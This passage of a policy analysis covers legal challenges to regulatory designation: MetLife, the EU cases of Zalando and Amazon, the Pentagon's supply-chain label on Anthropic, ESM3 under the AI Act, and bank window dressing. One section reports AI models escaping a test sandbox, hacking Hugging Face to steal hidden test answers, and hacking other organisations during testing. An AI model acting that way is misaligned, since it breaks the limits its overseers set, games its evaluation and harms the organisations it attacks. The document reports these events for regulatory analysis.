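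The FSOC lost *MetLife* because it refused to assess likelihood and assumed large losses without estimating them. The decision doesn't require a single reliable figure, a demand that would make designation impossible for the dangers that worry legislators most. An AI agency could give a range, explain what supports each end, and say why it would designate the model even if the true figure were near the lower end. It could also use evidence that is easier to get than a probability of attack, such as how often the model's safeguards fail in tests, who has access to the model, and how well the provider protects it from theft.

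The agency would also have to answer the provider's arguments about cost, including the one MetLife made. A small developer might argue that the paperwork would take its security engineers away from protecting the model, so designation would make theft more likely. The agency might have a good reply, such as giving small companies a longer deadline, but it would need to include that reply in its decision because a court judges a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

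### Suing the European Commission

A company can challenge a European Commission decision by bringing an action for annulment before the EU's General Court. It has two months from the day it is notified, plus ten days the court's rules allow for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to decide, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. If the company wins, the court annuls the decision. Appeals to the Court of Justice are limited to points of law.

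EU judges settle questions of law themselves. Where the Commission has made a complex technical or economic assessment, they look only for a "manifest error", which is roughly a mistake too serious for the decision to stand. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusion. The Commission had blocked a merger because it predicted that the merged company would later use its strength in drinks cartons to dominate the market for equipment that makes plastic bottles. It lost because its evidence for that prediction was too weak. The Court held that good evidence is especially important when a decision depends on a long chain of future events, as decisions about most AI risks do.

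The Commission could also repeat the FSOC's mistake by departing from its own guidelines on general-purpose models. Under EU case law, an institution that publishes rules for its own conduct cannot depart from them in a particular case without giving good reasons. If the Commission made one provider count a kind of computation that the guidelines exclude, that provider would have a strong case.

A provider has two months to sue over its original designation, but the AI Act makes it wait six months for reassessment, so its time to sue runs out first. The provider can sue over a refusal if the Commission has considered new evidence, but usually not if the Commission has only confirmed its earlier decision. A cautious provider would therefore sue at once, even if it expected better test results to settle the matter later.

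No provider appears to have challenged a classification under the AI Act. Most may have no decision to challenge, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk and falls under the extra duties automatically. Providers have the clearest opportunity for a challenge when the Commission rejects their arguments against that presumption.

### Zalando and Amazon

Apart from ByteDance's case under the Digital Markets Act, the closest European cases come from the Digital Services Act. That law puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. The AI Act also uses a numerical threshold and the term "systemic risk".

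The Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the second part of the business counts as an online platform. Zalando estimated from this part's share of sales that it had about 30 million users, while the Commission counted all 83 million people who used the site. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), the Commission won because Zalando could not tell which of the 83 million had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to assume that all of them had.

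The same reasoning could apply to AI providers. Suppose a provider used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total and says that 5 × 10^24 of them were used for experiments that the guidelines let it exclude. The remaining 9 × 10^24 would put its model just below the threshold. If its records don't show which computations were experiments, the Commission could cite Zalando's case to argue that all of them count.

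Amazon challenged the legality of the article that sets the criteria for designation, including the threshold, arguing that the duties violated several of its fundamental rights (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It accepted that the law could interfere with Amazon's rights but found the interference justified, according to BEUC (2025), a consumer organisation that had supported the Commission in court.

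Zalando said it would appeal (Law Society Gazette, *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*), and Amazon intended to do the same (AFP, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025). The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either case.

Zalando sued in June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Filed lawsuit against the European Commission's designation of Zalando*, so it waited 26 months for a judgment. A leading AI model could be obsolete by then. The duties also continue during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends them. In September 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reinstated the duty six months later. For most AI providers, a lawsuit would therefore matter more for their next model than for the one already designated.

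### Why thresholds are easier to defend

Legislators had already decided that platforms with 45 million users were dangerous enough to need extra duties, so the Commission only had to show that Zalando had that many. It did not have to predict that Zalando would harm anyone. The General Court did consider whether the legislators' decision made sense, and noted that marketplaces can help sell dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population. But judges give legislators wide discretion over such choices, and a general risk is much easier to show than a risk from one company.

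| | Automatic threshold | Individual finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the forecast? | The legislature, for a whole class | The regulator, for one company or model |
| What does the regulator have to show? | That the company crossed the line | That this company or model is dangerous |
| What can the company dispute? | The count, or the legality of the rule | The evidence, the reasoning and the procedure |
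| Example | Zalando, Amazon | MetLife |

A bank could not have brought MetLife's case against the $50 billion threshold, because Congress had set the number itself. An AI provider would face the same obstacle with the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which the Parliament and the Council wrote into the AI Act. If the Commission changed the number through a delegated act, the new one would be somewhat easier to challenge. Article 51 requires such changes to reflect the state of the art, so a provider could argue that this one did not, and the Commission would have to defend its evidence.

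The rules for counting training compute are more open to legal challenge than the compute threshold itself. A week after Zalando lost its challenge to its designation, the General Court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The fees depended on user numbers, and the court held that the Commission should have set its counting method in a delegated act. The Commission has set out its rules for counting training compute only in guidelines, although Article 53 of the AI Act lets it adopt a delegated act on how to measure compute. A provider just above the threshold could make the same argument, but it might fail, because the Commission also had no delegated act on counting users when it designated Zalando, and the court upheld that designation.

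A threshold can be easy to defend in court and still be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. To designate efficient models that fall below the threshold, a regulator has to make findings about each one, and it is most likely to lose in court when a designation depends on such findings.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most important American court decisions about designating an AI company come from a national-security dispute. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation bars Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. It is unrelated to systemic risk and imposes no safety duties on the company. But the government was predicting harm that Anthropic had not done, and two courts disagreed about how much evidence the government needed.

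The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop those too. It refused, and he designated it under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
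|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| On the evidence | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for finding a security risk |
| On the constitution | Retaliation for speech, and no fair procedure | No violation |

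*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the California court's reasons. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic cannot access its models once they are running in national-security systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to use it. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had criticised it in public.

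The procedure made the claim harder to believe. The official negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote the four-page risk assessment one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the same official told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. In court, he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, then dropped the point a week later. The judge concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

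The D.C. Circuit took a very different view of the same dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion, reports that the Pentagon's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. The majority found those reasons sufficient and, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Defense Secretary's job. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

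The Pentagon won in Washington with far fewer pages of reasons than the 300 or so the FSOC had given when it lost. The main difference is that the Pentagon's case involved national security, on which American judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation, it contrasted the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. Evidence in the California case indicated that Anthropic could lose several billion dollars in 2026 alone. MetLife had also put its costs in the billions, and Collyer faulted the FSOC for ignoring them.

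Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal the California ruling. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

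If the ruling stands, a US government that wanted to restrict an AI model would have a reason to call its decision a national-security measure. Many of the dangers that worry AI regulators, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, could easily be described as national-security threats. The government would then need less evidence than the FSOC did, and companies would have less protection against politically motivated designations.

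A safety regulator should also avoid forecasts like the Pentagon's, which concerned what Anthropic's managers might choose to do, something nobody can test. But the regulator and the provider can both investigate whether a model can break into a hospital network, and a court can compare their results.

National security does not always excuse the government from giving notice. The California court cited earlier D.C. Circuit decisions about groups designated as terrorist organisations and about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Unless there was a particular need for urgency, the government had to warn those it planned to designate, disclose its unclassified evidence and let them reply before it decided. When the government's only failure was not following these steps, the D.C. Circuit left the designation in place and sent the case back for a proper procedure.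 That remedy would suit an AI model that may be dangerous, because the provider could respond while the safety duties continued to apply.

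## ESM3 and designation below the compute threshold

The European Commission does not appear to have designated any AI model by individual decision, so no judge has considered how the Commission would prove that a particular model is dangerous. The most detailed public case for such a decision concerns ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's provider should have the four extra duties, but they also conclude that the AI Act, as the Commission interprets it, does not cover ESM3.

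### What ESM3 is and how much compute it took

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model predicts missing words. When designing a vaccine, for example, researchers can use it to try out thousands of variants on a computer in a fraction of the time a laboratory would need.

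ESM3 comes in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion are available only through the online service of the developer, EvolutionaryScale, which applies safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the small version because it would be the easiest for an attacker to get. They report that it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, on 771 billion tokens. That can hardly be right for a model of its size:

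6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP is almost certainly the training compute of the 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3, which would have needed only two or three passes through its training data to use that much. The small model would have needed about 165 passes.

The mistake matters to the argument because the paper assumes that the version anyone can download counts as a general-purpose model. That small version probably took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, the level at which the AI Office starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The large version is above that level, at about a tenth of the compute that triggers the systemic-risk presumption, but it is behind a filter.

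### Can a protein model be general-purpose?

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, however dangerous other models may be. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other products. ESM3 easily meets the last condition, since other software can screen the proteins it designs before a laboratory makes them.

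The best argument that ESM3 meets the other two conditions comes from recital 98. It states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general and as competent at a wide range of tasks. ESM3 was trained by self-supervision, which means it learned to predict hidden parts of its data, and even the small version has enough parameters.

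Qureshi and colleagues also list what ESM3 can do: generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, label a protein's function and improve a design over several rounds. A biologist would call these different tasks, but a lawyer for the provider would argue that they are all protein modelling. The Act does not define "generality", so the text supports either view.

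The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model, because their indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include those that play chess and those that simulate weather or "physical systems", a category that seems to include proteins.

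The paper argues that this defeats the purpose of the law, since Recital 110 names easier access to weapons as a systemic risk and a model can contribute to that risk without producing human language. This is a fair criticism of the law, but it does not make ESM3 general. The definition selects models for their breadth, and ESM3 raises concern because of its depth in a single subject. If breadth within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature might also qualify, though few people think it needs testing for weapons risks.

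The Commission could still depart from its test, which is only indicative, because the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. It would have to explain why, and EU judges would decide for themselves what "general-purpose" means. A provider contesting designation would probably start by disputing the Commission's reading of that term.

### The alleged danger

The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. According to the paper, ESM3 could make four of them easier. The researchers based these judgments on the model's documentation and did not test them by experiment.

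They cite earlier work by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson to argue that a tool can matter even if it makes no single step easy. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step, and a tool raises that to 60% for four of them:

without the tool: 0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

with the tool: 0.6^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 1.6%

The overall chance of success doubles, although no single step changes much. But these numbers are invented, and the starting probability matters as much as the doubling. If one of the other steps, such as obtaining materials without being caught, succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, the overall chance rises from about 1.6 to 3.2 in 100,000. The paper acknowledges that its chain combines the practical barriers into a single step.

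Specialists disagree about how much biological tools add to the risk. Peppin and colleagues (2025), cited by Qureshi and colleagues, think today's tools are unlikely to add much, while others expect a large effect. The seven ratings alone would be weak evidence for a designation in court. The Commission would do better to order a controlled comparison of people working with and without the model on harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones.

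Even a well-supported designation might come too late for the small version of ESM3. The usual safeguard would be to restrict who can use the model, but copies are already in circulation. Designation would have more effect on how developers release ESM3's successors.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

If ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the Commission would next have to find that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission must consider.

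| Point | Criterion | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion; Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | 771 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Llama's |
| (c) | Training compute, or an estimate from cost, time or energy | About 10^24 FLOP for the largest version |
| (d) | Types of input and output, "e.g. biological sequences" | Protein sequences, structures and functions |
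| (e) | Benchmarks, range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and tools | Strong at protein design; does not act on its own |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Unknown |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Unknown |

The case for ESM3 depends mainly on point (d) and on its reputation as a leading model for protein design, which is relevant to point (e). That reputation comes from research first published in July 2024, so it may be out of date. Point (d) mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators were thinking about biology. But the annex covers only general-purpose models, and a chatbot trained on both text and DNA would fit the phrase better than ESM3.

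The annex does not set a minimum number of criteria, and recital 111 provides only for an "overall assessment". The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", so one strong criterion might be enough. This leaves room to designate an unusual model, but a provider, unlike a bank, has no score to check in advance.

Point (f) of Annex XIII contains the annex's only numerical threshold, which a model meets when its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Digital Markets Act also uses 10,000 business users, but only alongside two other thresholds. Under Annex XIII, availability alone is enough, so a large cloud platform might bring a model to the threshold on the day it adds the model to its catalogue, before anyone has tried it. Meeting the threshold creates a presumption that the model has a high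 impact because of its reach, which the Commission weighs with the other criteria when deciding whether to designate the model.

The presumption is of little use for a model like the small ESM3, because people who download a file may never register with its provider. It suits a popular model with ordinary abilities, such as Reed in the invented scorecard. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains why such a model might need extra duties. If the model has a political or cultural bias, each conversation may have a tiny effect, but millions could shift what a society believes. The researchers consider this effect less severe than the dangers of frontier capabilities but say it is "almost certainly" happening already.

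Röttger and colleagues propose that providers above certain thresholds report their monthly users. Their measure counts only people who interact with a model directly, and leaves out the separate danger of hospitals or power companies depending on a model. A regulator using it would see Reed's 300 million users but not the 3,600 services that depend on it.

### Qualified alerts and the scientific panel

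According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind it and give a contact at the provider.

myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, on the power to designate, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. This probably makes little difference, since the Commission could respond to an alert on the other ground by designating the model on its own initiative.

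The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Most members work in universities. The panel includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI evaluator Marius Hobbhahn and Cassidy Nelson, who has co-written a report on biological tools and the AI Act. Members may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence, and they must publish their declarations of interest.

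The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert without being asked, but a simple majority of the panel (31 of the 60 members) must vote to issue it. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an investigation or close the alert. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.

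Before acting, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can then demand documents, evaluate the model or require the provider to reduce the risk. Although an alert guarantees a quick first answer, the Commission does not have to designate the model and has no deadline for deciding.

The panel may also struggle to get evidence. At least a third of its members, 20 people, must authorise a request for a provider's documents, and the AI Office can refuse it. Only providers of general-purpose models can be compelled to supply documents, but the panel might need those documents to show that a model like ESM3 is general-purpose. Outside experts can avoid this problem with the downloadable version by testing it themselves.

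### Supervisory judgement in bank scoring

When supervisors use the Basel Committee's exception to override a bank's score, they must also document their reasons, and their counterparts from other countries review the decision so that all of them apply the same standard. Like the score, their judgement must be based on how much damage the bank's failure would cause, not how likely the bank is to fail.

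Supervisors turned one recurring use of this power into something close to a formula. In 2022 the Basel Committee agreed to calculate a second score for the global banks of the European banking union, taking account of how closely their home countries had integrated bank supervision. Supervisors use this score to adjust how much extra capital those banks need, but they cannot use it to remove a bank from the list.

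Bank supervisors also start with much better information. A bank close to the cut-off has already reported 13 indicators, so supervisors who override the result already know the bank well. The AI Office would be judging a model whose provider may never have reported anything to it.

The AI Act also relies on judgement much more than banking regulation does. In banking, the score classifies most banks correctly and supervisors correct a few cases. If companies keep learning to train capable models with less compute, individual designation decisions could become the main way to bring the most dangerous models under the rules. Yet those decisions get no peer review comparable to the Basel Committee's. The AI Board is told about an investigation, but the result does not need its approval.

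### Is discretion worth the uncertainty?

ESM3 is a good reason to give officials some discretion over which models they designate. A compute threshold low enough to cover the small version would have to be less than a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP, and it would also cover a huge number of harmless models. An official who can consider what a model does can pick out the few that pose a risk.

Designation below the compute threshold creates uncertainty for small developers. A developer can work out whether its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, but not whether officials will one day find the model "equivalent" to the best. The extra duties would start only after a decision with reasons, which limits the burden. Still, the Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the tests it would use and, after its first few designations, the results that led to them.

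Discretion also gives companies more chances to lobby. They can argue about a fixed threshold when legislators write or amend it, but individual decisions let each provider press its own case while officials are hesitating, and let governments do the same for a company they are proud of. Officials also face pressure to be stricter. Uuk reports on an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders in November to use every enforcement power, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

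The most likely problem is that regulators won't use the power to designate. The FSOC chose no company for designation in more than four years, under both strict and easier guidance. The EU was slow even to set up the scientific panel that issues alerts. Applications for the panel closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed it almost nine months later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By then the duties for systemic-risk models had been in force for ten months.

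The quickest remedy that Qureshi and colleagues propose is to designate ESM3 under the present law, preferably alongside new guidelines that count breadth within a field such as protein biology as generality. Both steps require stretching the word "general". The paper also suggests amending Article 51 so that the Commission could apply the Annex XIII criteria to any model, general-purpose or not. This would take years but would fit the problem much better. Finally, it suggests using other laws, for example by adding biological models to the EU's export controls, though these controls would do little about misuse inside the EU.

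### Practice up to December 2026

The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work mention no qualified alert or designation. An alert could have stayed confidential, since the list of what the panel must publish includes neither alerts nor the AI Office's reasons for closing them. A designation would be harder to miss, because the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models.

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). It also designated Reddit and Roblox that day. The decision concerns ChatGPT as a service with many users and does not affect how the AI Act classifies the models behind it.

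Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is about one new person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had listed above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, not counting the work of finding dangerous models below the threshold. The scientific panel is also at an early stage. At its meeting on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on biological and other risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

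### The Hugging Face break-in and unreleased models

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, including the small ESM3. They were trying to steal the hidden answers to their test. The Next Web reports that one of them was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and that they got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

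Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that these incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If the model is already on the EU market, the duties apply and its provider has to report serious incidents. Unreleased models are harder to cover, because the definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(8) excludes them from the whole Act.

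An unreleased model in a safety test fits that exclusion closely. Its escape does not put it on the market, because the company has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a model that falls outside that definition, even one that has broken into several companies.

One argument for wider coverage is that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks from development onwards and to notify the Commission before a large training run is complete. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not cover models before release. Stan likewise describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. This argument works for a model that the company intends to sell in the EU, but not for one it plans to keep for itself.

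The other argument applies to models that staff use every day. A model that writes the code for a company's products is no longer just a prototype. Recital 97 exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. An AI company that depends on an unreleased model might therefore be covered, though no court has considered the point.

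Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office and published an account of it. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, still complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company's blog post.

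The European Commission responded with formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, to which the panel contributed after a special meeting on 9 October. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It could do this without designating any model because both companies already provide models in the EU. It would have much less power over a company that had never released one.

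California deals with this more directly, since SB 53 requires large developers to submit regular reports that cover their internal use of models. EU legislators would have to change the definition in Article 3(63) to create an equivalent that covers models a company never intends to sell.

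## Year-end window dressing by banks and avoidance of AI thresholds

A company can also escape designation by changing the figures a regulator measures without making its business less dangerous. Banks do this through window dressing, which means shrinking just before a reporting date and growing back soon after. Several studies find that the G-SIB score gives banks a reason to do this. AI developers can't do the same with training compute, because it never falls, but they have other ways to keep a model below a threshold.

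### How a bank shrinks in December

Ten of the 13 indicators in the G-SIB score measure a bank's position on the last day of its financial year, which for most banks is 31 December. The other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) are totals for the whole year. A bank knows the date in advance and knows roughly how close it is to the next step in the capital surcharge.

Repo lending is among the easiest activities for a bank to cut at year-end. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, one firm sells a security to another and agrees to buy it back at a set price, often within days. This is in effect a short loan with the security as collateral. A bank can let the loans it has made this way expire in late December and make new ones in January. Many repos are with foreign financial firms, so a single repo can count towards size, interconnectedness and cross-border activity.

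Derivatives are contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. The score counts their notional amount, the sum used to calculate the payments, which is usually far more than either side could lose. Suppose a bank has one contract on $100 million and an opposite one on $90 million. The two mostly cancel out, but the score counts $190 million. Through what bankers call compression, the bank can replace both with a single $10 million contract that carries the same market risk.

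### A bank that drops one step

A hypothetical bank with €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 236, just above the boundary at 230, would face a surcharge of 1.5%, or €15 billion of capital. If its score were below 230, the surcharge would be €10 billion.

In mid-December the bank lets €50 billion of repo loans to foreign banks expire, waits two weeks before renewing them, and uses the money to pay off short-term debt. The table's total for exposures is the actual figure for the end of 2024, and the other two totals are invented.

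| Indicator | Total for all banks in the sample | Weight | Fall in the bank's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | €112,282 billion | 20% | 0.9 |
| Claims on other financial firms | €8,000 billion | 6.67% | 4.2 |
| Foreign claims | €20,000 billion | 10% | 2.5 |

The score falls by 7.6 points to about 228, and the bank needs €5 billion less capital. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than debt, the bank saves €250 million a year. If its repo lending earns 0.2% a year, giving up €50 billion of it for two weeks costs less than €4 million. The calculation leaves out the debt the bank paid off, which could lower the score further.

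Window dressing also harms other firms. Those that borrow through repo find fewer lenders at the end of the year, which can make markets more volatile. Banks that do not window-dress get higher scores, because each score is a bank's share of a total that other banks' window dressing has shrunk.

### Separating manipulation from an ordinary December

A fall in December does not prove manipulation. Customers may prefer to hold cash over the holidays, and banks have other reasons to look small at the end of the year, such as levies and rescue-fund contributions based on year-end figures. Researchers therefore need something to compare the fall with.

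*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018) compared G-SIBs with other banks at the same year-ends, using estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017. Scores fell by 2.3 points on average in the last quarter. They fell by a further 3.2 points at banks that had to report their indicators but were not G-SIBs, and by a further 11.6 points at the eight G-SIBs. The fuller version, *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (European Central Bank, 2019), also found larger cuts at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

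*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) used a similar method on 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020. Year-end scores fell by about 5 points at all banks, by 4 more at banks that reported their indicators, and by another 12 at G-SIBs, for a total of about 20 at G-SIBs. Some G-SIBs cut their scores by more than 70 points. The paper estimated that up to 13 banks had avoided a higher capital requirement in at least one year, and that three of them would otherwise have joined the G-SIB list. Together the 13 saved more than €31 billion of capital.

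Those numbers are less certain than they look, because the scores for every quarter except the last one of each year are estimates. When the year-end scores were estimated in the same way, instead of taken as reported, the number of banks fell from 13 to nine. It fell to five under the further assumption that banks outside the EU were window-dressing heavily. But banks also trim their balance sheets at the end of other quarters, so comparing quarter-ends probably understates the year-end dip.

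G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways, and they may have cut back in December even before the surcharge existed. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) first compares the eight US G-SIBs with 20 other large banks from 2013 to 2019. Of 13 indicators, only derivatives fell significantly in the fourth quarter in statistical terms, by 13.4% relative to the other banks. To account for seasonal differences that predate the surcharge, the paper then uses records of interest-rate derivatives going back to 1996. Beyond any such differences, the G-SIBs' fourth-quarter holdings of swaps fell by about 10% relative to other banks after the surcharge began in 2016, and their holdings of forwards fell by about 24%.

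Some other rule for the largest banks could still have begun to matter at the same time. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) addresses this possibility best. It uses confidential data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, covering 97% of the world's derivatives traded off exchanges. It compares 15 banks whose scores were usually no more than 40 points below a boundary with 55 that were above a boundary or far from one. Few other rules would affect a bank with a G-SIB score of 225 differently from one with a score of 180.

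Before 2016, derivatives fell by about 5% at year-end in both groups. Afterwards, the year-end fall stayed about the same at the 55 banks but grew at the other 15, reaching more than 20% in 2019. After allowing for differences in size, capital and business, the study attributed eight percentage points of the fall to the G-SIB rules. This was equivalent to €30 trillion of derivatives, about 5% of the world total and roughly half of the total December contraction. Naylor (2024) later gave a range of 3% to 5%.

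The paper may overstate this effect. Its printed formula adds the fall before the end of the year to the rise after it, then divides by the average of the two neighbouring quarters. A bank whose derivatives go from 100 to 90 and back to 100 therefore gets a figure of 20%, although its derivatives fell by only 10%. If the paper's results use the formula as printed, the true effect is about half as large. There would still be a difference between the two groups of banks.

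### Which banks respond most

The bank in the worked example is just above a boundary, but Naylor and colleagues found the sharpest cuts at banks just below one, which were trying to avoid a higher requirement. Banks just above a boundary cut less. The researchers suggest that these banks expect supervisors to use their judgement and move them back up if they fall below it.

A shortage of capital also matters. Garcia and colleagues found that G-SIBs in the bottom quarter of the sample on one measure of capital cut their scores by 22 to 27 points more than other G-SIBs. For those in the bottom quarter on both measures, the difference was about 37 points. Only a few banks were in this position, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. Using a worldwide sample, Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that G-SIBs near a boundary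 or with high surcharges made the largest cuts, and that G-SIBs reversed the cuts early the next year.

The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA disputed this on behalf of the banking industry, denying in a joint reply to the Basel Committee that there was robust evidence of window dressing. Migueis and Peirce (2025), writing for the Federal Reserve, found only limited evidence that G-SIBs manage their activities to avoid higher surcharges. But they asked whether the surcharge had led banks to reduce the risk they pose, which a bank does not do by shrinking only for the reporting date. Banks make temporary cuts because they lose less business that way than with lasting ones, so this finding fits quite well with the evidence of window dressing.

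### Averaging over the year

The obvious remedy is to measure banks on more days. The table shows the effect of the invented bank's two-week dip under different rules, assuming its figures are constant for the rest of the year.

| What the score uses | Fall in the score | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| The last day of the year | 7.6 | 228 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 1.9 | 234 |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 0.6 | 235 |
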